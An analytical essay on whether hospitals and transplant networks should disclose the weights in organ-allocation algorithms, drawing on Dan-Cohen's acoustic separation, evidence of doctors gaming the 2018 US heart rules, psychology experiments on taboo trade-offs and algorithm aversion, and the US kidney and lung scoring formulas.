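Partial disclosure has a precise model in criminal law. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, starts from Jeremy Bentham's observation that a ban on stealing and an instruction to judges to hang thieves are two laws, addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen calls the first a conduct rule, because it guides the public, and the second a decision rule, because it guides officials. He argues that the two kinds of rule need not match, though lawyers often assume they must. To show this, he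 imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only the rules meant for it, a condition he calls acoustic separation.

His example is duress, the defense that someone committed a crime because of a threat. If people know that the law excuses those who give in to threats, some may give in too easily. If the law doesn't excuse them, courts will punish people for yielding to pressure that might have overcome the judges too. Soundproof rooms remove this conflict between deterrence and compassion, because the public hears only the prohibition, while judges hear that they should not punish a defendant who acted under duress.

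Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial acoustic separation, because some rules are more likely to reach officials than the public. He neither claims that anyone planned this nor endorses it. He concludes that the separation is compatible with the rule of law but raises moral dilemmas.

An automated system has acoustic separation if its program applies a rule that the people affected don't know about when they act. For example, a hospital could tell doctors to choose treatments on medical grounds alone, while its program treats the use of a heart pump as a sign that a patient is close to death. Doctors who don't know this have no reason to give the pump to patients who don't need it, so the sign stays reliable. A formula that doctors could look up would not count as separation, however complicated it was.

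Duress is an unusually easy case, though. As Dan-Cohen notes, when judges are more lenient than the public rule, nobody is likely to complain that he expected to be punished. But when a secret rule helps one patient get an organ, another patient goes without it and has good reason to complain. A prohibition also directs other people's conduct, while a hospital that promises donors it will favor the sickest patients is describing its own. If its program favors someone else, the promise is false. The duress example therefore supports silence about some decision rules, but not deceiving donors, which Sidgwick's reasoning would allow.

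### Four ways to disclose part of a trade-off

Dan-Cohen asks in a footnote whether the public could guess the secret rules from patterns of outcomes. For the invented hospital, that depends on which part of its trade-off it discloses.

The program could publish the formula without disclosing anything about individual cases. This protects the recipient's medical record and spares doctors and families a painful conversation. It also hides the data the program used, so an outdated blood test may go unnoticed. Families can infer very little of the missing information. If urgency has a weight of w = 0.7, patient B can work out from her own figures that the recipient scored above 0.59. She can also infer that the recipient's urgency score was above 0.41, since even someone with a perfect benefit score would need that much urgency to score above 0.59, but she can learn little else about the recipient.

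A second option is to announce that urgency and benefit both count, but keep w secret. This protects agreement among people who could not have settled on a number, and makes it harder to calculate how to move a patient up the list. It also hides who loses when the two aims conflict. An outsider who knows the patients' scores can estimate w from the results. If she sees A beat B and D beat C, she knows w is between 0.56 and 0.7, the same range the committee's choices implied earlier. If she sees n such comparisons, with break-even weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the remaining range for w will average about 2/(n + 1) wide, or about 0.02 after 100 comparisons. Staff at a large transplant center might see that many, but a patient sees only one and usually doesn't know the other person's scores.

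The hospital could instead show the weights only to auditors. This protects a software company's trade secrets and still lets someone competent look for errors. Patients have to trust the auditors without knowing which weight the auditors accepted. The large center can still work out w from the outcomes. The auditors could partly make up for the secrecy by publishing how many organs went to each age group.

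Finally, the hospital could publish the procedure that produced the weights, including who sat on the committee and what evidence they used, but not the weights themselves. This would let people object to a conflict of interest or a missing expert, and protect the committee from disputes over exact values. Anyone with the data could still calculate the weight if the committee chose the one that would have minimized deaths in a published set of past cases. If the members voted instead, outsiders could only try to infer the weight from outcomes. If the hospital followed the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal to reserve hard choices for people, those cases would have no fixed weight to recover.

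Publishing the formula without discussing cases seems the easiest of these to defend, provided patients can see their own data, because most of what remains hidden is other patients' data. The other three can leave patients unaware of a number that may decide whether they live, so the hospital needs a good reason to choose any of them.

### Gaming and the 2018 heart rules

The best practical reason for partial disclosure is to limit gaming, which means changing a score without changing what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the hospital's program adds 0.2 to the urgency score of any patient on a heart pump. At w = 0.7, B loses to A, 0.59 to 0.72. If B's doctor gives her a pump she doesn't need, her urgency score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and her total to 0.73. B now gets the organ, although she is no sicker.

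Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national allocation rules, replaced three priority levels for adult heart patients with six. Patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart, could now qualify for status 2, the second-highest level. Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, reports that 13 percent of patients had a balloon pump at transplant before the change and nearly 40 percent did after.

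Such a comparison cannot rule out that doctors everywhere had started to prefer the pump. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (Varshney, Berg and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared seven intensive care units at American transplant centers with seven units in Canada or at American hospitals that do no transplants. Each unit supplied two-month snapshots of its admissions before and after the change. The researchers counted how many patients received a temporary heart device, such as a balloon pump, when worsening heart failure left the heart unable to pump enough blood.

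| Intensive care units | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| American transplant centers | 32 of 126 (25.4%) | 52 of 122 (42.6%) |
| Other hospitals | 13 of 53 (24.5%) | 20 of 83 (24.1%) |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of receiving a device at a transplant center roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.19, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 4.24). The study is small, but a general change in medical practice is an unlikely explanation because the figures elsewhere stayed flat.

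In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020) used the national registry to compare 1,606 patients who joined the waiting list before the change with 1,567 who joined in the same months a year later. They worked out which of the new levels each earlier patient would have had. The share of the later group in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected. At the time of joining, the use of balloon pumps had risen by 4 points, and the use of low-dose drugs to strengthen the heartbeat had fallen by 18. Requests for exceptions, in which a center argues that a patient deserves a higher level than the criteria allow, had risen by 12 points.

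Transplant centers' greater use of devices does not prove that doctors were gaming the rule. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* suggests instead that the new system gave hearts to patients at greater risk, as OPTN intended. The study excluded patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Among the other high-urgency patients, fewer died or deteriorated on the waiting list after the change, and three-year survival stayed about the same. But the death rate in a high-priority group also falls if healthier patients join it. Carmack cites a study by Hanff and colleagues of 3,638 patients in status 2, which found that those with balloon pumps were less likely to die while waiting than those with other qualifying devices. The balloon pump patients' risk was closer to that of patients in status 3, so many of them probably ranked too high.

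Some doctors may have been compensating for a flaw in the rule. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease, who generally gain little from the devices that earn priority. Most joined the list in status 4 but tended to be in status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Even if these patients deserved more priority, an unnecessary pump is a bad way to get it. In a briefing, OPTN (2025) acknowledges that the 2018 rules may have encouraged temporary devices for patients who would have been better off with a longer-lasting one.

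### Whether secrecy would stop the gaming

In the invented example, keeping the exact weight (w = 0.7) secret would not have stopped B's doctor, because she only needs to know that a pump can raise B's rank and cannot lower it. To stop her, the hospital would have to hide that pumps count at all, which is hard when doctors have to report each patient's devices and can see who gets the organs.

Secrecy would also favor insiders. A center with hundreds of patients could work out the rule from its own results, and another could hire someone who had sat on the committee. Patients at a small center that accepted the secrecy would be at a disadvantage.

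The heart data only partly support this reply, because centers also responded unequally to a public rule. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and colleagues, 2021) found that 91 of 96 centers gave significantly more patients high priority than expected, with the unexpected increase ranging from 4.8 to 50.4 percent. But researchers could measure this because the criteria were public. Parker and colleagues needed to know what the new levels required in order to sort earlier patients into them.

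Exceptions leave more to judgment, and centers vary even more in how they use them. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that the share of a center's patients with an exception request ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 25.9 percent, though the extremes may come from very small centers. Regional boards approved 96.9 percent of requests. A doctor who knows what a board will accept clearly has an advantage over one who assumes the written criteria are final.

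OPTN responded to the balloon pumps by tightening the rule and keeping it public. Except in emergencies and some other cases, a center would have to show that drugs had failed to stabilize the patient before it used a pump. The board approved this in December 2023, according to OPTN's policy notice (2023), which has the same title as Carmack's briefing (2023). Carmack reports that between 65 and 83 percent of 2,206 earlier status 2 registrations with a balloon pump would not have met the new requirement. This probably overstates how many pumps were unnecessary, since centers did not have to try the drugs first or record that they had.

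An earlier revision suggests that centers respond quickly to stricter criteria. After OPTN changed what centers must show to extend a patient's time at certain priority levels, extensions under those criteria fell by nearly half over two years (OPTN, 2025). Forms citing a blood clot in a heart pump fell from 699 to 3. The counts do not show how many of the 699 were unjustified, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to patients' health alone.

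Another remedy is to score patients on things that doctors cannot easily change. Ahn and colleagues describe a risk score built from five blood test results and the use of a few major devices. Using a balloon pump does not raise a patient's score, so OPTN could publish such a score with less fear of gaming. The score also predicts deaths on the waiting list more accurately than the six levels do.

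### Seeing a system and controlling it

Both full and partial disclosure assume that somebody will act on what they learn. Ananny and Crawford object in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people often equate seeing a system with understanding and governing it. An auditor who reads w = 0.7 in the hospital's code knows how the program ranks patients, but not how doctors will respond to the ranking. She may also have no power to change it.

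The heart rules illustrate both problems. The levels were public, and commenters warned in 2016 that centers would use balloon pumps to move patients up. OPTN's committee tightened the criteria somewhat but kept the pump in status 2 because the mortality data at the time supported it. Researchers documented the shift in 2020, the committee reviewed its own three-year figures in October 2022, and the board approved a stricter rule more than a year later. Openness let people see the problem from the start, but OPTN took five years to agree on a remedy.

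Exception requests have a similar weakness. A patient moves up as soon as the center submits the request, and the regional board typically receives it three days later. Of the 11,508 patients whose requests Ahn and colleagues studied, 3,007 received a heart before the board received the request. The boards later denied requests for 174 of these patients. The 163 with complete records had bypassed 11,374 patients, any of whom could otherwise have received one of those hearts.

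Ahn and colleagues want boards to review requests before patients move up. That would let the boards control the decision as well as know about it, but it could delay urgent transplants. Even with immediate upgrades, 124 patients died or became too ill for a transplant before their requests reached a board.

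## Experiments on how people react to open weighing

Defenders of concealment predict that people who see officials openly weigh lives will trust those officials less or care less about saving lives. Psychologists have tested part of this prediction, mostly by giving people a short story and measuring their reactions minutes later. The results support it much more strongly for taboo trade-offs than for tragic ones.

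### The hospital director's decision

Tetlock and colleagues gave each of 228 people one of eight versions of the story about the hospital director. The director faced either the taboo trade-off (a transplant for a boy named Johnny or money for the hospital) or the tragic one (Johnny or another boy). He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it after long thought. He then either saved Johnny or didn't. Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it on 7-point scales, and the researchers combined several of these ratings into an outrage score.

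| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When the director thought for a long time, average outrage rose from 3.23 to 4.48 for the taboo trade-off, between money and a child's life, and fell from 4.37 to 3.18 for the tragic one, between two children's lives. The researchers expected this. Thinking for a long time about the taboo trade-off treats the comparison as a real question, which fits the claim that comparison destroys a commitment. Doing the same with the tragic trade-off shows that the director takes both lives seriously.

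The evidence therefore gives some support to concealment where a health service weighs money against lives, as in most first-order decisions. It counts against concealment in second-order decisions, such as which patient should get a liver. A hospital that visibly struggled over that choice would probably anger people less than one that seemed to find it easy.

Even for taboo trade-offs, the support is narrower than the averages suggest. Long thought increased outrage mainly when Robert went on to save Johnny. When he refused, outrage was high either way (5.14 versus 5.71, not a statistically significant difference), because people mainly objected to the refusal. A hospital that turns patients away to save money would therefore avoid little anger by hiding its deliberations. It would have to hide the refusal itself, as British dialysis doctors seem to have done with elderly patients.

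These results are hard to apply to software because the stories combined speed with ease. Readers may have minded how quickly Robert chose between two boys, or how easy he found it. A program ranks patients in a fraction of a second, with no sense of difficulty. If people react to it as they did to Robert when he decided quickly, a hospital might need to show them how long its committee spent choosing the weights.

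Every participant also knew what Robert was choosing between. The experiment compares different ways of weighing, so it can't show whether people would have reacted better if the hospital had hidden the trade-off from them.

### Outrage and commitment

Tetlock and colleagues also asked participants whether they would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Participants were more willing after the taboo story than after the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on a 7-point scale), the opposite of what we would expect if open comparison wore down the commitment to saving lives. They were most willing when Robert had thought for a long time about the taboo trade-off (5.33, against 4.46 when he decided quickly). The researchers call this "moral cleansing", meaning that people who encounter a forbidden comparison reaffirm the value it threatens.

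Their other experiment on taboo trade-offs found something similar. They recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist views. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and a house, and sales of things that Americans could not legally buy, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. The forbidden sales provoked much more outrage (4.48 against 2.68), except among libertarians, who hardly minded them.

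Before these students read the list, the researchers asked half of them to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalize the sale of adoption rights. They asked the other half afterwards. Among liberals, willingness to help was 4.35 when they were asked before the list and 5.68 when they were asked after it. Among conservatives, it was 4.48 and 5.46. Socialists were keen to help and libertarians were not, and the order made almost no difference to either group.

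These results count against the idea that a single open comparison weakens people's commitments. But participants only said what they intended to do, and the story about Johnny may have convinced them that hospitals need more organs. People may also defend a value the first time someone puts a price on it but stop after seeing it priced many times. The libertarians showed little outrage and little interest in defending the value, as a community that no longer objected might. But there were only 12 of them, and nothing suggests that repeated exposure to prices had changed their minds.

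### Describing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one

Because people judge the two kinds of trade-off so differently, officials have a reason to present a taboo trade-off as a tragic one. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) explain the taboo by distinguishing four ways of organizing relationships: sharing within a community, ranking people by authority, treating people as equals who take turns or match contributions, and pricing things in a market. A trade-off offends people when it applies one of these where they think another belongs, especially when it puts a market price on something the community shares, such as the care of children.

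Officials have to make some of these trade-offs anyway. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials escape blame by obscuring them, passing them to someone else or putting them off. They think that making a trade-off transparent is "likely to be the least effective strategy" for political expediency, or even for social peace. They are predicting what officials can get away with, not judging what officials should do.

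Robert could truthfully say that he was choosing between Johnny and other patients, because the money might buy equipment that saves them. When Robert decided against Johnny after long thought, outrage was 5.71 if the alternative was money and 3.33 if it was another boy. Redescribing the choice would probably reduce outrage by less than this difference, because the other boy was a particular child already on the waiting list, while nobody knows yet whom the equipment will save.

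Whether such a redescription hides anything depends on what the money would buy. Suppose the hospital would spend all of it on monitors that doctors expect to prevent two deaths. "One life or two" is then accurate, and the public learns more from it than from a line in a budget. If most of the money would go on salaries with no expected effect on deaths, the same words would mislead people. One way to check is to publish the sum and the spending plan next to the description. If people would accept the decision only without that information, the redescription hid something they cared about.

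### Why people object to moral decisions by algorithms

People who object to open weighing may partly be objecting to maximizing, which means choosing whatever does best on a fixed measure and ignoring everything else. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) proposed in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* that people expect algorithms to decide this way and dislike it in moral matters.

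In the first study, 707 people considered one of seven decisions at a health insurance company. On a 5-point scale, they rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than an employee to maximize. In the second study, 706 people rated how likely they would be to leave the company if it gave the decision to an algorithm. The average ranged from 1.81 for choosing who receives advertisements to 3.38 for deciding whether to cover a prescribed medicine. The more a decision involved people's moral convictions, the more likely they said they would be to leave (a correlation of 0.93 across the seven decisions).

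Two more studies, with 201 and 405 participants, included a choice of which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. Dietvorst and Bartels told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. People still leaned more towards the human for the decisions they considered more moral, so doubts about accuracy cannot easily explain the pattern.

Their last study comes closest to testing disclosure. In it, 1,605 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines the insurer covers. Half also read that the decision-maker would be trained to maximize "specific concrete measures of outcomes" and to consider only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how strongly participants intended to leave the insurer, on a scale from 1 to 5, excluding those who failed a comprehension check.

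| Decision-maker | Aim not stated | Aim stated |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Stating the aim worsened reactions to the insurer by 0.56 points with an employee but only 0.17 with an algorithm, presumably because people already assumed that the algorithm would maximize. So a company that openly uses an algorithm seems to lose little by admitting what the algorithm does. It has more to gain from hiding that it uses one, since replacing the employee with an algorithm worsened reactions by 0.81 points when the company didn't state its aim.

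When the company stated the same aim for both, the gap between them fell to 0.42. Maximizing therefore seems to explain about half of the objection. Some of the rest may come from a belief that machines are inflexible. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI follows rigid criteria and is largely incapable of morally complex judgments. They valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria when a case requires it. A hospital doesn't provide negotiability by publishing its weights, though it might by letting patients appeal.

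The insurance study is limited evidence about tragic trade-offs because covering a medicine sets a patient's health against an insurer's money, a trade-off many people would consider taboo. Participants also learned only that the insurer would maximize, not how much weight it gave to health or cost. People might react differently to a hospital that disclosed how it chose between two patients.

Based on work by Dietvorst and Bartels, Chicago Booth, the business school where they teach, suggests that organizations consider giving a human the final say in clearly moral decisions, partly because the result "will feel more acceptable". This gives patients a real safeguard if the human can overrule the program and sometimes does. But if a doctor approves every ranking, the hospital has only changed how the decision looks, and she may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for weights she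 didn't choose. A hospital could show whether the safeguard is real by publishing how often its doctors overrule the program.

### A law for a driverless car

Publishing a rule can also change what people think is right. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, had 952 American adults read about a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads towards two cyclists. It can either hit them, seriously injuring both, or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its only passenger.

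Huang told some participants that the law requires the car to protect its passengers first. Others read that the law requires the car to minimize casualties without favoring passengers, and the rest read that the law does not cover such a situation. Participants judged Charlie's decision to sacrifice the passenger, which was the same in every version.

| What the law says | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
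|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Minimize casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

More than four in five people accepted the sacrifice whatever the law said. People were more likely to call it morally required if they read that the law required the car to minimize casualties than if they read that there was no law. Here, openly stating a rule about whom to injure seems to have increased support for following it.

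That makes later approval of a published rule harder to interpret. Huang warns of a feedback loop in which a law changes people's moral judgments, which then increase support for the law. If a hospital published w = 0.7 and most patients agreed with it a few years later, their agreement would be only weak evidence that 0.7 was right. The experiment also leaves some doubt about why participants' judgments followed the law. Charlie broke it in the version that protects passengers, so some participants may have been objecting to disobedience. Before asking participants for their judgment, Huang also tested whether they had understood the legal rule, which may have hinted that the rule ought to matter.

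Avery (2025) argues in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* that laws lose some of their moral authority as AI contributes more to making them. If the same is true of a hospital's formula, which doesn't have the authority of a law, people may more readily accept a weight that a committee debated than one that a model learned from data.

Huang also asked the 106 people who considered the sacrifice prohibited to say who should bear some moral responsibility for it. They could choose more than one party. The company that created Charlie was the most common answer (66 percent), followed by lawmakers (43 percent), the car's owner (32 percent) and Charlie (11 percent). Only 6 percent chose none of these, which counts against Danaher's hope that machines will reduce blame, though Huang's list may have prompted some people to hold somebody responsible.

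The name Charlie could also have affected the answers. Huang acknowledges that it may have encouraged people to think of the car as a person. Mayer (2023) found that people judged the actions of human drivers and autonomous vehicles differently, and suggests that making the vehicles seem more human might reduce public criticism after accidents. A manufacturer could do this without changing or disclosing how its cars distribute risk. Unlike a friendly name, Robert's redescription at least gives people a reason they can assess.

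### Choosing between imperfect systems

People don't always refuse to make a trade-off openly when asked. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about hiring, mortgages, medical insurance or prison sentences. Participants first rated how acceptable it was for a human or an automated system to assess the risks behind these decisions.

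They then chose among four versions of the automated system. For some participants, the less biased versions were also less accurate, and most of these participants favored accuracy.

| Setting | Human assessment acceptable | Automated assessment acceptable | Favored accuracy over less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% | 68% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% | 75% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% | 78% |
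| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% | 80% |

Participants' priorities depended on the setting when reducing bias made it easier for an employee to find out whose sensitive data had trained the system. Most put fairness first for hiring (76 percent) and prison sentences (63 percent), but privacy first for mortgages (60 percent).

People can evidently answer explicit questions about competing values, and their answers depend on what is at stake. The study is weaker evidence about whether they think such trade-offs are legitimate, because Bosri and colleagues had removed the neutral answer after a pilot, and participants could avoid choosing only by skipping the question. In the hiring example, the bias was a preference for brunettes. Few people consider equality between hair colors sacred, and more people might have refused to trade accuracy against racial equality. All the participants saw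 the trade-off they were choosing, so the study did not compare open trade-offs with hidden ones.

A majority can also accept a trade-off that mostly harms other people. For prison sentences, participants from minority groups found automation less acceptable than other participants did. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers made several such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital that used a survey to set its weights would still need to check whether the patients who lose under those weights accept them.

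### When people are less outraged by a machine

A calm public isn't necessarily a good sign. In eight studies of reactions to gender discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). Another version of the paper, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, reports that people were also more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after algorithmic discrimination than after human discrimination.

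If that result holds up, it comes closer to measuring lost commitment than anything in the other experiments, and it counts against concealment. People reacted more calmly to the algorithm and were more willing to accept the prejudice. By analogy, a program that quietly ranks older patients low might do more to weaken the belief that everyone's life has equal worth than an open age limit that people protest. The analogy is loose, because discriminating against women in hiring doesn't save anyone else's life.

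### How to measure a slow loss of commitment

None of these experiments followed people for years, which is how long a shared commitment might take to fade. Outrage in a short study could even be misread, because someone who no longer minds a price on a child's life won't be outraged by one. High outrage may therefore show that the commitment is still strong.

A better study could use the order in which hospitals publish their formulas. Suppose a country's transplant hospitals have kept their weights private and agree to publish them. Researchers could draw lots to decide which areas publish now and which publish in five years. Each year they would record how many residents register as organ donors and how angry residents are at a story like Robert's. The explanations discussed here predict different results in the areas that publish first, compared with the others:

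| Effect of openness | Anger after five years | Donor registration after five years |
|---|---|---|
| It wears down the commitment to saving lives | Lower | Lower |
| It provokes a lasting defense of that commitment | Higher | Higher |
| People get used to it and care as much as before | Lower | Unchanged |

Registration could also fall because donors dislike the particular weights. To distinguish this from a general loss of commitment, researchers could ask about unrelated choices between money and lives, such as spending on road safety. Those answers should change only if the general commitment has weakened.

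The study would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in registration from 50 to 47 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350 people.

This assumes that people decide independently, but neighbors share local news and hospitals. If researchers surveyed 200 people in each area and 1 percent of the variation in registration lay between areas, they would have to multiply the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about 3. Each group would then need about 13,000 people in 65 areas, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had fewer than 30 people for each version of Robert's story. The two groups would need 130 areas in total, and few countries have that many transplant hospitals, so researchers might have to settle for detecting a larger fall or study a more common service. National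 news coverage could also reach the areas that had not yet published, which would make any effect harder to detect.

A cheaper experiment could measure how much trust and willingness to donate a hospital loses when people discover that it hid how it makes decisions. Researchers would tell one group immediately how a fictional hospital chose between two patients. They would give another group a vague letter and reveal the real rule a month later, then compare the groups' trust in the hospital and willingness to donate. The earlier example of a hospital that deceives its donors assumed the size of this loss, and this experiment could begin to replace that assumption with evidence.

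## Kidney and lung allocation in the United States

Organ allocation in the United States tests openness over a longer period than any of these experiments, because officials, surgeons and patients have argued in public for over twenty years about who should get an organ. Surgeons performed 41,119 transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about half of them kidney transplants, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Organ Transplantation* (2026). More than 100,000 people were on the waiting list in May 2025. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees it. A computer ranks the candidates for each organ, and regional nonprofits called organ procurement organizations are supposed to offer the organ in that order.

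### Ranking patients by the years they would gain

The old kidney rule gave little weight to how long a transplant would last. It could give a young donor's kidney to an older patient with few years to live, or an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a summary of David Robinson's research. OPTN's contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, began rewriting the rule in 2003.

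Early drafts of the kidney allocation policy were designed to maximize life-years from transplant, the extra years a patient would probably live with a new kidney than without one. If a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a transplant and 15 without, and a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with one and 5 without, the younger patient would get the kidney because the gain is 20 years rather than 7. A 2008 proposal of this kind would have consistently favored younger patients.

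One patient who objected had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that gradually destroys the kidneys, and had delayed kidney failure through healthy habits. Under the proposal, such a patient would rank lower because they would be older when their kidneys failed. This objection is stronger than a general complaint about ageism because the rule would penalize some people for looking after themselves.

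The next plan reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the fifth of candidates expected to live longest. It matched the other kidneys by age, with donor and recipient no more than 15 years apart. The federal government argued that using age so explicitly would violate the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programs that receive federal money.

The kidney allocation rule that took effect in late 2014 kept an earlier proposal's plan to reserve the best fifth of kidneys for certain candidates, but dropped its plan to match the rest by age. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) scores each kidney by how long it should last and each candidate by expected survival after a transplant. The top 20 percent of kidneys go first to the top 20 percent of candidates, and waiting time largely decides who gets the rest.

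Expected survival depends on age, diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants, so older patients rarely rank in the top fifth. A defender of vague aims could point out that people accepted age as one input to a survival estimate after rejecting it as an open criterion. But older patients also won a concession, because life expectancy no longer mattered much for most kidneys. Researchers who simulated the rule predicted that median survival per recipient would rise by only 0.23 years, or 4.6 percent.

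Robinson, in *Voices in the Code* (2022), presents the redesign of the kidney allocation system as a rare case of a community building a life-and-death algorithm in a relatively inclusive and accountable way. Patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials worked on it from 2004 to 2014. Robinson thinks public input produced more agreement, though the law limited what the public could choose. He also found that an outsider couldn't understand the system from published documents alone, and that a few minutes with an insider could change his view of it.

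Few people in the public debate over age and fairness paid attention to the boundaries of the regions that shared organs, although waiting times varied up to twentyfold between regions. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung that became available just across the New Jersey border would have gone to someone there, even someone less sick. Although the boundaries had always been public, it took a lawsuit to get the network to replace the fixed regions with circles around each donor's hospital.

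### A race adjustment in a published formula

A measurement can also contain an unnoticed value judgment. Kidney candidates who are not yet on dialysis start accumulating waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20. Doctors estimate it from a blood test, age and sex. Many formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients, as Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) explain in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*.

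One widely used formula multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. A patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 therefore scored 20.9 and earned no waiting time. She would qualify only when her unadjusted estimate fell to

20 / 1.159 ≈ 17.3

If her kidney function declined by 2 points a year, the adjustment would cost her about 1.4 years of waiting time.

OPTN banned these formulas in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment and to restore their lost waiting time. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years and the average about 2.4. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of these candidates received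 a kidney during the study period.

The study behind these figures, led by Rohan Khazanchi, linked the policy to an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. It found no significant change among other candidates (an increase of 0.6). A commentary published with the study concluded that the policy hadn't harmed other groups. That is probably right on average, since total transplants were rising. If every extra kidney had come from the other candidates, who outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one, their rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. But because kidneys are scarce, some people must have waited longer than they would have under the old rule.

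The race adjustment was public, and doctors used the formulas every day, but a patient reading the allocation rule would have seen only the threshold of 20, which looks like a medical fact. Publishing a rule and its weights therefore isn't enough if nobody examines the measurements that go into it. Because the formulas were open, hospitals could more easily recalculate old estimates without the adjustment and work out how much waiting time each person had lost. This would be much harder with a model whose operators couldn't trace its use of race.

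### The lung score

Since March 2023, OPTN has ranked lung candidates by a composite score out of 100. According to Valapour and colleagues, OPTN based the weights partly on several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers how much people value each aim from the options they choose. This analysis gave 15 percent of the score to biological disadvantages and 20 percent to access for groups such as children. OPTN's lung committee then asked for further analysis of how to weigh urgency, survival after transplant and efficiency. Access made up 25 percent of the final score.

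OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) prints the formulas, so anyone can compare two candidates. Let u be the share of the next year that a candidate is expected to lose without a transplant. Urgency then earns

25 × (25^u − 1) / 24 points

and survival after transplant earns 25 points multiplied by the share of the next five years that the candidate is expected to live.

Suppose candidate G would probably live 146 days of the next year without a transplant, so u = 0.6, and three of the next five years with one. G has blood type O and is at a hospital 800 nautical miles from the donor. Candidate H would probably live 292 days of the next year without a transplant and four of the next five years with one. H has blood type A and is 40 nautical miles from the donor. Both are adults, neither has donated an organ, and for simplicity neither gets points for height or antibodies.

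| Component | Maximum | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 6.14 | 0.94 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 14.99 | 19.99 |
| Blood type | 5 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 7.69 | 9.99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **33.82** | **31.22** |

G gets the lungs, mainly because of urgency and blood type. Urgency and survival can each contribute up to 25 percent of the score, but the urgency formula is steeply curved, so G earns only about 6 points for urgency despite being expected to live less than half of the next year without a transplant. A patient who knew only these percentages could easily misjudge her chances.

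The score also put a price on life, though only a careful reader would notice. Half of the distance points depended on the cost of travel. The formula for those points divided the cost of a trip by 116,989.1, apparently the cost in dollars of the longest trip it allowed for, and multiplied the result by 5, so one point corresponded to about $23,400. One point for survival corresponded to 73 days of expected life after transplant, so the score traded a year of life against about $117,000 in travel costs. Ranking G against H therefore involved a taboo trade-off between life and money as well as a tragic one.

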